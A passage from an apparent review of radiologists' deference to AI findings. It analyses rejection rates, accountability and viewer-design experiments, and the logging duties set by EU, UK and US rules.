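Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both growing deference and learning as explanations for the fall in rejections, which roughly levelled off after the second year. They add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and liability.

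In the acceptance-rate formula, learning raises the share of true flags that radiologists accept, growing deference raises the share of false flags they accept, and better software raises the share of flags that are true. All three reduce rejections, so nobody can tell from the vendor's log and the reports which of them caused a drop.

Expert review of the early rejections would help show why rejections fell. At Northwell, experts sided with the radiologist in about 86% of cases where only the AI had flagged an embolism. If the same were true here, then of the 30 flags per 100 that radiologists rejected in the first year, about 26 were false and 4 were true. Had radiologists then learned to recognise the 4 true ones, they would still have rejected 26. A drop to 12 would mean either that they had begun to accept at least 14 false flags or that the software was producing fewer of them. Northwell's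 figure may not apply to this hospital system, but learning to accept true flags can explain a large fall only if many of the early rejections were mistakes.

The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans. If that rate had stayed constant while rejections fell by 18 percentage points, radiologists would have reported embolisms on nearly two more scans in every hundred. But they reported embolisms on 10.1% of scans before AI and 10.3% afterwards, and the researchers saw no discernible change over time. This is consistent with the AI gradually raising fewer false alarms. It could also reflect changes in the patients, because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% between the two periods. The vendor's log should contain the number of flags for each year, which would help show which explanation is right.

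The mix of hospitals may also have contributed. The average rejection rate weights each site equally, regardless of size, and three sites joined the original three during 2020. If radiologists at the newer sites rejected fewer flags from the start, the average would have fallen without anyone changing their behaviour.

### Differences between radiologists

By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's flags, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. The researchers take this as evidence of large, lasting differences in how radiologists work with AI. But much of this spread could be due to chance, because many radiologists saw very few flags.

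After AI was introduced, the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which would produce about seven flags a year. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans read only 300 between them, so they would have averaged less than one flag each. If every radiologist had seven flags and the same 13% chance of rejecting each one, about 38% would reject none, and about 5% would reject three or more, a rejection rate of at least 43%. The real differences between radiologists may still be considerable, but they are probably smaller than the published range suggests.

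Female radiologists agreed with 88% of flags on average and male radiologists with 82%, but this comparison has the same problem, because the averages give a radiologist with two flags as much weight as one with two hundred. Agreement was not clearly related to experience or workload.

The vendor's log also recorded whether radiologists moved the pointer over the AI's key image. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

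| Average share of positive alerts hovered over | Agreement when the AI flagged an embolism |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists in the lowest group skip the alerts and rely on their own judgement, while those in the highest group examine them closely and find reasons to disagree. This is plausible, but hovering is a poor measure of attention. A radiologist can check the artery on the full scan without pointing at the alert, or leave the pointer over it while thinking about something else. The log also gives the hover time as exactly one minute for every radiologist, which looks like a default value or the result of rounding, so the recorded times can't be used to tell a glance from careful study.

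The groups are also small, and the statistical evidence for differences between them is only moderate (p = 0.029) in a study that tested many relationships. A department should not use hover rates to judge whether a radiologist is checking the AI properly.

### What later scans revealed

Second scans give only limited evidence of whether the AI or the radiologist had been right, because few of the patients they had disagreed about were scanned again. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days. The published percentages and test statistic are consistent with 48 of these patients in whom only the radiologist had diagnosed an embolism and 26 in whom only the AI had flagged one.

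| First scan | Both then found no embolism | Both then found an embolism | Only the radiologist then found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found an embolism | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Only the AI found an embolism | 65% | 31% | 4% |

A negative second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong, because patients diagnosed with an embolism normally receive blood thinners, and the clot may have gone by the next scan. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both found an embolism on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of patients who returned. The 54% therefore does not show that radiologists who overruled a negative AI result were usually wrong.

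The cases where the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag are more concerning. In about 8 of these 26 patients, both the AI and the radiologist found an embolism on the second scan. The radiologist may have missed some of these clots the first time, while others may have formed later. An expert could re-read the first scans to see whether the clots were already visible. Doctors are more likely to order another scan for patients who remain unwell, so these 26 patients do not show how often rejections are wrong in general.

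### Safety nets in breast screening

Breast screening can provide better evidence about deference when radiologists record their own decision before they see the AI's. In the workflow mentioned earlier, an arbitrator reviews mammograms that only the AI flagged. According to the 2026 review of human–AI interaction, this extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with only a small increase in recalls. About 83% of these cancers were invasive, and 47% measured 10 mm or less.

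In this workflow, each flag comes with two human decisions that the AI cannot have influenced. A screening programme can therefore count how often a flag resulted in a recall and how many of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. It can also follow up the women whose flags the arbitrator dismissed.

The German PRAIM study tested a safety net on a much larger scale. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, it included more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. The AI labelled a mammogram normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and otherwise gave no prediction. The suspicious labels served as the safety net. This design would avoid the middle-range probabilities that made radiologists less accurate in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But a radiologist may search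 less carefully after seeing a "normal" label, which is the risk that Taib and colleagues identified. A count of responses to the safety net would not reveal this effect.

AI can also act as an independent reader. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that added an AI system to the reading of mammograms from 55,000 women. When AI and radiologists read independently, a programme can compare recall rates for women flagged only by the AI and women flagged only by a radiologist.

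A lower recall rate after AI-only flags could mean that the AI raises more false alarms, so it would not by itself show automation neglect. The programme would also need to know how many women in each group had cancer. If it recalled few women after AI-only flags but found cancer in a large share of those recalled, it was probably dismissing some flags that deserved a closer look.

### Why experiments and clinics may disagree

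Experiments usually include far more cases of disease than ordinary practice. In the study by Taib and colleagues, 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, whereas the 2026 double-reading study assumes a rate of about 6 per 1,000 in screening. Researchers need many cancers to get useful results from a few readers, but readers may search differently when they expect to find something. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes an experiment designed to examine this problem, with equal numbers of women with and without cancer.

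The harm a bias can do also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses 16% of these cancers, as in the double-reading study. It would then miss about one cancer per 1,000 women. If radiologists' detection of the cancers the AI missed fell by 32 percentage points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, they would miss about one extra cancer for every 3,000 women screened. Whether the AI was still worthwhile would depend on how many other cancers it helped radiologists find.

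AI errors were also unusually common in these experiments. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and for 28 of 60 in the study by Taib and colleagues. Radiologists who notice frequent errors may become more careful than they would be in clinical practice, where a program may be right for days at a time. In practice, they could therefore follow a larger share of its rare mistakes. The 2026 review cites an experiment in which radiologists were more likely to accept suggestions from a more accurate AI. It also suggests that an expert who mistrusts a program at first may come to rely on it too much as it grows familiar, a change that experiments lasting a few sessions would miss.

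Radiologists in an experiment may try about as hard as they do at work, even though their mistakes do not harm patients. Agarwal and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Their participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for patient care. Both results suggest that participants made a normal effort, though a bonus is a poor substitute for the fear of missing a cancer or being sued.

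Radiologists might defer to the AI more when they are short of time. Participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, longer than many hospital radiologists can spend on a chest X-ray. In the embolism study, radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags during the day and 15.4% at night, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only an indirect test of time pressure, because night shifts vary in how busy they are. A better test would compare each radiologist's decisions in busy and quiet hours.

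People may read more carefully when they know that someone is watching. The three radiologists in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues knew about the eye tracker but not its purpose. Agarwal and colleagues recorded clicks and reading time without explicitly telling participants. Neither study compared people who knew about the recording with people who did not, so we cannot tell whether knowing changed how anyone read. Bernstein and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2023, when they varied whether the AI result would be kept or deleted.

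## Does recording the decision, or redesigning the viewer, make readers defer less?

Radiologists may defer to an AI result more if they know it will stay on file, according to a small experiment with chest X-rays. Experiments outside radiology suggest that accountability can also make people check a machine's advice more carefully, depending on what they have to answer for. Asking radiologists for their own reading before they see the AI's makes them follow the AI somewhat less, whether it is right or wrong.

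### Keeping or deleting the AI result

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists decided for each X-ray whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray came with the label "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from a different AI program each time. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong: four cancers were labelled "normal" and eight healthy chests "abnormal". The radiologists were told in one session that the AI results would be deleted, and in the other two that they would be kept. In the second of these two, a box also marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled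 abnormal.

The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision on those 12 X-rays, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Session | False negatives (4 cancers labelled normal) | False positives (8 healthy chests labelled abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
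| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

The wrong AI labels caused most of the harm. Keeping the AI result on record added 6.3 percentage points to the false negative rate, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and 5.5 points to the false positive rate (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists see agreeing with a recorded AI result as legally safer, because someone could later discover that they had overruled it.

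These differences rest on very few readings. The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth suspected that the experiment was about the readers' behaviour and had not noticed whether the results would be kept or deleted. Five radiologists reading eight healthy chests make 40 readings per session, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings. For the four cancers, the difference is about one reading in 20.

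The experiment also did not compare recorded decisions with unrecorded ones. The experimenter wrote down every answer in every session, and the radiologists believed that the researchers would compare their performance, so they were accountable throughout. The only thing that changed was whether the AI result was kept. A viewer that stores adjudications keeps the AI result and also records who made the decision about it.

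Bernstein and colleagues think the effects would be larger in practice, where mistakes have legal and professional consequences. This is plausible, but those consequences could also make radiologists look harder at the image. More agreement with the AI isn't always harmful. When the labels were correct, the radiologists did better in all three AI sessions than they did without AI. If keeping the result also increased agreement with correct labels, it could improve average accuracy when the program is good.

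### What people have to answer for

The more hopeful prediction, that accountability makes people check the machine, comes largely from experiments with simulated flying. Skitka's *Automation* describes a typical task. Students keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watch gauges and a map, and an automated aid announces events that need a response. In one experiment, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew the gauges were always right.

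Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with a task of this kind in 2000. Participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, according to a summary in *Check the box!* (2023). A department that used its interaction log mainly to compare reading speeds would hold radiologists accountable for speed instead.

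Professionals may respond less to being held accountable than students do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier tested trained pilots on airline-style cockpit automation and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Radiologists sign every report, so they are probably more like these pilots than the students, and one more log may add little.

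There have been few replications. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. For *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) searched for published work on accountability and automation and found only this experiment and the one from 2000.

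Wilkins then ran an experiment with 40 people who played a computer game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, all three related to play in the game, but not on how demanding they found the game. This is fairly close to comparing a logged system with an unlogged one, although an interview is a stronger form of accountability than a log that nobody may ever open.

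Both predictions about accountability could be right, depending on the audience. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide and do not know their audience. People who know what their audience wants to hear can just agree with it. A radiologist who expects a lawyer to ask why the report contradicts the AI knows that disagreeing with the AI is the decision that will need defending. AJMC (2026) reports that researchers have already put such cases to mock jurors. Radiologists have more reason to try to be right if they expect an expert colleague to compare their reading with a biopsy.

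### Reminding doctors that they are responsible

Telling doctors that the decision is theirs seems to do little on its own. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomised licensed physicians to four groups that differed in what they read about responsibility, and analysed the results of 96. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2, and could then revise their first answer.

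| What the physicians read | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Responsibility prompt when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The prompt at the moment of disagreement improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The drop in the shared-responsibility group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

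The physicians who received the prompt agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so the prompt did not make them defer less. It may have helped mainly by making them reconsider their own mistakes. Liu and Wu used written cases, not images, and warn that physicians might start to ignore the prompt if they saw it every day.

*Check the box!* describes a similar result among people choosing job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, while those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not.

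### Reading before the AI appears

A viewer can hide the AI findings until the radiologist has entered a provisional reading. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one sees first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI output from the start. The other eight entered their own reading before seeing the AI output, and could then change their answers.

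| | AI visible from the start | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an abnormality that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer abnormalities) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer abnormalities) | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy overall | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which the reader found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The radiologists who read first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was right 94% of the time, a small drop in their accuracy on those cases could cancel a larger gain on the cases it got wrong. With so few participants, the differences in accuracy could also be due to chance. The order made almost no difference for abnormalities that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked hard for those anyway.

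Reading first took no extra time, as both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who read first were less inclined to say the AI had made them faster, giving an average rating of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also revised only 5% of their answers that differed from the AI's. A hospital might therefore pay for a program whose advice radiologists seldom use.

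Radiologists in another experiment were much more willing to give up a first reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes work by Pesapane and colleagues (2026), who altered some AI results to make them wrong. Radiologists followed the wrong result in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they read first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). A first reading therefore gave limited protection, though the order may still matter, because some of the 65 readings might have been wrong without AI too.

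Measures that interrupt automatic acceptance, like this one, are called cognitive forcing. In simple one-off decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But the same paper cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures did not reduce AI's influence on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

Even if reading the image before seeing the AI findings does little to reduce deference, it adds the radiologist's unaided reading to the audit trail, which would otherwise lack it. That reading is useful only if the radiologist made a real effort. Someone who knows the AI findings are one click away might enter "normal" just to see them.

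A complete before-and-after record also needs a good reference standard. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) stored the first decision, the AI output and the final decision while 51 secondary-school students read 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. Measured against the labels in a public database, accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of a radiologist and two trainees then judged 23 of the X-rays too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy by the panel's standard rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The conclusion about whether the students had relied too much on the AI depended on how the researchers treated the ambiguous X-rays.

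### Boxes, scores and explanations

A box shows the radiologist where to look, which should make a false alarm easier to dismiss. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, false positives fell from 86.0% to 80.5% when a box was added, which could be chance (p = 0.19), and false negatives fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04).

The second result is odd, because the four missed cancers were labeled "normal" and so never had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists saw the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement.

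Boxes can also slow readers down. AuntMinnie reports that in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers took 34 seconds on images with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Some of the extra nine seconds may be due to harder images, since a complicated mammogram probably gets more marks.

A simple flag can outweigh the confidence scores meant to help radiologists discount uncertain findings. Fogliato and colleagues showed a percentage for every abnormality and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start reported 20% of the abnormalities scored between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those scored between 60% and 65%. The scores were nearly the same, so the triangle probably accounts for much of the jump. The rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who read the image before seeing the AI output. A department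 could presumably change how often its radiologists report an abnormality by moving the threshold for the flag.

Teaching people about errors takes time once rather than on every scan. *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who only received prompts to verify it. In other simulations, people who had experienced the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. A radiology department could similarly show new users a set of the program's typical mistakes.

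Explanations are meant to let the radiologist check the AI's reasoning, but the results are mixed. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, according to AuntMinnieEurope, explanations significantly reduced how often radiologists followed wrong results, whichever came first. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and explanations did not restore it. In a third experiment, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, only doctors who were not radiologists improved significantly.

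This may be partly due to the effort of checking an explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them was easier than doing the task unaided. A radiologist can quickly check an outline around a nodule. A heat map spread over half a lung is less helpful, and the 2026 review reports that some heat-map methods locate abnormalities on chest X-rays very poorly. It is less clear how much reading time explanations add.

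### Asking for a reason

A viewer could also require a reason whenever the radiologist rejects an AI finding. Fogliato and colleagues proposed this for urgent abnormalities where the AI is very confident, comparing it to judges explaining why they depart from sentencing guidelines. They did not test it, and noted that forcing people to think can make them less willing to use the AI. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists recording overrides among common designs but gives no effect size.

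The earlier estimate for Mayo's implant viewer was about 180 false boxes a day. If the viewer required a written reason for every rejection, and each reason took ten seconds, radiologists would spend an extra half hour a day writing them. They could avoid this work by accepting the boxes, so a rule meant to encourage independent judgement could encourage deference instead.

Asking radiologists for a reason whenever they change a reading after seeing the AI output would avoid this problem. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for such changes. When they changed a mammogram's grade, their reasons were split fairly evenly between seeing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason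 was trust in the AI. A quality reviewer could look first at the changes based on trust alone. However, the viewer would have to store the first reading, and people do not always know why they changed their minds.

### When the click becomes a habit

A required click is supposed to make the radiologist stop and decide. But if nearly every AI finding is correct, the radiologist presses "accept" hundreds of times without any bad result, and the click can become a routine step in moving to the next scan, like dismissing a cookie notice. The radiologist may then accept a false finding before judging it, and the assessment record will not show that this happened.

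Default answers encourage the same habit. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists rated the probability of each abnormality on a slider that started at 0%. About three-quarters of the answers stayed at 0%, and the researchers could not tell whether the radiologists were sure the abnormality was absent or had not bothered to move the slider.

An interaction log could contain signs of habitual clicking. The radiologist might accept a finding within a second of its appearing, accept it before scrolling to the slice that shows it, accept ten findings in quick succession just before signing, or accept a long run of findings without changing any.

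A short reading time may mean that the radiologist was careless or that the image was easy to read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in the German screening study took a median of 16 seconds over mammograms the AI had labelled normal, 30 seconds over those it had left unlabelled and 99 seconds over those that triggered the safety net. An alarm for readings under 20 seconds would therefore go off mostly for mammograms labelled normal. Some of those readings may have been careless, even though most of the women will have been healthy.

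The more accurate the AI program, the weaker the evidence that a radiologist who accepts every finding is deferring to it. If 70% of the program's findings are true, a careful radiologist who accepts 98% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones has about a one in 800 chance of accepting 20 in a row. If 95% are true, the chance is about one in four.

It is unclear whether anyone has validated these signs in radiologists. As a precaution against inattention, Baltay and colleagues repeated one analysis without the answers that students had given in under three seconds when working without AI, but they did not test whether those students had been inattentive. In the eye-tracking study by Matsumoto and colleagues, the reader who spent the least time on images with a correct box was also the one whom wrong boxes misled most, but this is only a hint because it comes from one of three readers.

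To properly validate signs of deference such as fast clicking, researchers would need to mix known AI errors into a set of old scans and check whether the radiologists who click fastest also accept the most errors. Until then, the signs are best used to choose scans for a blind re-read.

### Comparing a logged viewer with an unlogged one

It is also unclear whether anyone has compared radiologists using a viewer that logs each decision with radiologists using one that does not. Such a comparison would have to separate the effect of clicking from the effect of being recorded, because a required click interrupts the reading and could change decisions even if the viewer stored nothing. One group could read without clicking, a second could click knowing that the viewer discards the answers, and a third could click knowing that it stores the answers under the radiologists' names. Researchers could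 measure deference in all three groups from the signed reports.

The radiologists would also need to know who could read the log and for what purpose, since lawyers and colleagues might affect their decisions in opposite ways. This would be hard to simulate realistically in a laboratory. A hospital about to introduce logging could instead switch it on in one reading room at a time, in random order, and have experts check the AI findings that radiologists agreed with before and after the switch.

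The study would have to be far larger than the one by Bernstein and colleagues, which had 40 readings of false alarms per session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 80.5% to 86.0% between two separate groups, researchers would need about 720 such readings in each group.

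## What do laws and professional standards require to be logged?

None of the main rules on medical AI in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom expressly requires a hospital to record that a radiologist rejected an AI finding. From August 2028, EU law will require most newly designed AI programs for medical images to keep automatic logs, but it does not list what those logs must contain. American privacy law requires a log of activity in systems that hold patient data. Professional bodies come closer to asking for a record of the decision, but they mostly want the rate at which radiologists disagree with the AI, not a record of each case.

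### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to certify the device before sale, which applies to most software used to detect disease on images. Some requirements apply to the provider, usually the manufacturer, and others to the deployer, here the hospital.

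Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, to the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, and to the hospital's monitoring of its operation.

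The Act does not specify which data to record, as the AAI Institute points out. A manufacturer would presumably log when an image arrived, which version of the program analysed it, what the program found and whether it crashed. A radiologist's rejection of a finding could also count as a relevant event, since a rise in rejections can indicate a fault. But radiologists often reject findings in another company's software. If the program sends a box to the PACS and Dr A dismisses it in the PACS viewer, the program cannot log the decision because it receives no information about it.

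Article 12(3) requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, to identify the people who verified each result. There is no equivalent requirement for medical devices, which makes it harder to argue that Article 12 already requires logs to include the radiologist's name and decision.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that where people and AI work together, logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight rather than a single wrong output. This is a good argument for better logs, but a manufacturer could reply that Article 12 requires traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and that the radiologist is not part of the system.

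### Oversight without a record of it

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. The article does not mention the opposite error, automation neglect.

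An image viewer that doesn't log decisions could still satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that radiologists be able to reject an AI finding but doesn't require a record of whether they did. Without a log, though, a hospital would have little evidence that its oversight worked. It could show that its radiologists were trained and had a reject button, but not whether they ever used it.

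Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for hospitals, which must also use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it operates. The full text of *Article 26* limits the hospital's duty to keep logs to those "under their control". If the program runs in the manufacturer's cloud, the hospital may have no logs to keep unless its contract gives it a copy.

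The EU AI Act requires hospitals to keep an AI system's logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Six months is short for radiology. If a radiologist wrongly rejects the AI's box around a real nodule in January, the hospital could delete the log in July, and the cancer might not be discovered until the patient's next scan the following January. A hospital would have trouble defending the six-month minimum for software used in breast screening, where women commonly return after two or three years.

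### When the duties begin

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start by a year, to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time.

Many programs will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer first sold a type and model before August 2028, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a copy in 2029 of a program released in 2027, and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer would have to keep AI Act logs for it. Manufacturers update imaging AI often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, depending on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030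 in any case, and these may include systems used by public hospitals.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some duties where the device rules already give equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The power covers Articles 12, 14 and 19 but not Article 26. If the Commission limited the logging requirement for medical devices, hospitals would still have to keep whatever logs the system generated, but the system might generate fewer.

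A second reform could change much more. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the EU's medical device rules, and lawmakers were still debating the proposal in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The German association of testing companies warned in a press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some of the association's members certify devices, so it has an interest in the outcome. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed amendments that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

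The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the Act where most duties do not apply directly. In exchange, the Commission has to write equivalents of several articles, including 12, 14 and 19 but not 26, into the machinery rules. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, manufacturers would still have to build in logs, but hospitals would lose the explicit duty under Article 26 to keep them.

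In late November 2026, both the device rules and the AI Act still covered medical devices that use AI, as the reform had not changed this (Manis, 2026, *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*). Hospitals already have a related duty to take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who use AI, although the Omnibus makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

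### What the device rules already require

Since 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each device's quality, performance and safety, including complaints and feedback from users, for as long as the device is in use. They must summarise the results in a report at least every two years for most imaging AI, or every year for devices in the higher risk classes.

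Manufacturers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. Serious incidents include events that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, so an AI error can count even if Dr A catches it in time. A false box around a blood vessel would probably not count. A significant rise in less serious incidents can also require a report, and a jump in false boxes might qualify if it exceeded the error rate in the product's documentation.

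A manufacturer needs data from hospitals to notice such a jump, but the regulation doesn't require hospitals to count rejections or report them. Its rules on reporting by health professionals mostly require governments to encourage it. The manufacturer may therefore learn only about the errors that prompt a complaint.

British law is similar, but since October 2024 it has also required UK providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must give the company, the product name, the current software version, and the years in which the product was first installed and the current version was installed, according to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists.

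The inventory would not always identify which version produced a particular AI finding. If a hospital updated a program in June 2026 and overwrote the old entry, the inventory would show that the current version arrived in 2026, but not whether that version produced a finding from April 2026. The hospital could fix this by keeping old entries and adding exact dates.

The audit trail should include the scanner's software version as well as the AI's, because a change to either can affect the AI's results. The College describes a breast screening site where the AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all mammograms, after a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software. The upgrade had changed the image processing, and the AI needed a new threshold. An audit trail with only the AI version would have shown a sudden rise in false alarms with no change in the software to explain it.

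### American rules on access and monitoring

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has a Security Rule for electronic patient data. The rule's audit-control standard requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use such data. A separate provision requires hospitals to review these records regularly, so storing access logs without ever reviewing them would not comply.

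The standard does not list the events to record, so a hospital could comply fully without storing any radiologist's decisions on AI findings. In practice, it leads hospitals to keep access logs to detect snooping and theft.

The Security Rule requires hospitals to produce certain documentation and keep it for six years. This clearly includes written policies, but lawyers disagree about whether it includes every raw log entry, and many hospitals keep the logs for six years to be safe.

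The Security Rule also applies to outside companies that handle identifiable patient data for a hospital, such as a cloud-based AI vendor. If the hospital removes patients' identities first, as Mayo Clinic Florida did, only the hospital can link an entry in the vendor's log to a patient.

After a device is released, the FDA requires its manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to within ten working days, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. They must keep a file on each event for two years. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a particular device after release.

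No general FDA rule requires hospitals to monitor the accuracy of their AI or record how radiologists respond to it. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers plan how they will monitor performance after release and describe the plan in some applications. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind manufacturers.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which data sources people rely on, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' interactions with a device affect its performance over time. Records of radiologists' decisions on AI findings would help answer the last question. But the agency stated that it was not proposing new requirements.

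### What professional bodies recommend

Five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued the broadest professional statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They call the ability to "accept and store AI results along with radiologist feedback" a crucial technical feature. They also want the PACS to let radiologists modify AI results, and the corrected results to go back to the vendor. Most PACS did not allow this at the time.

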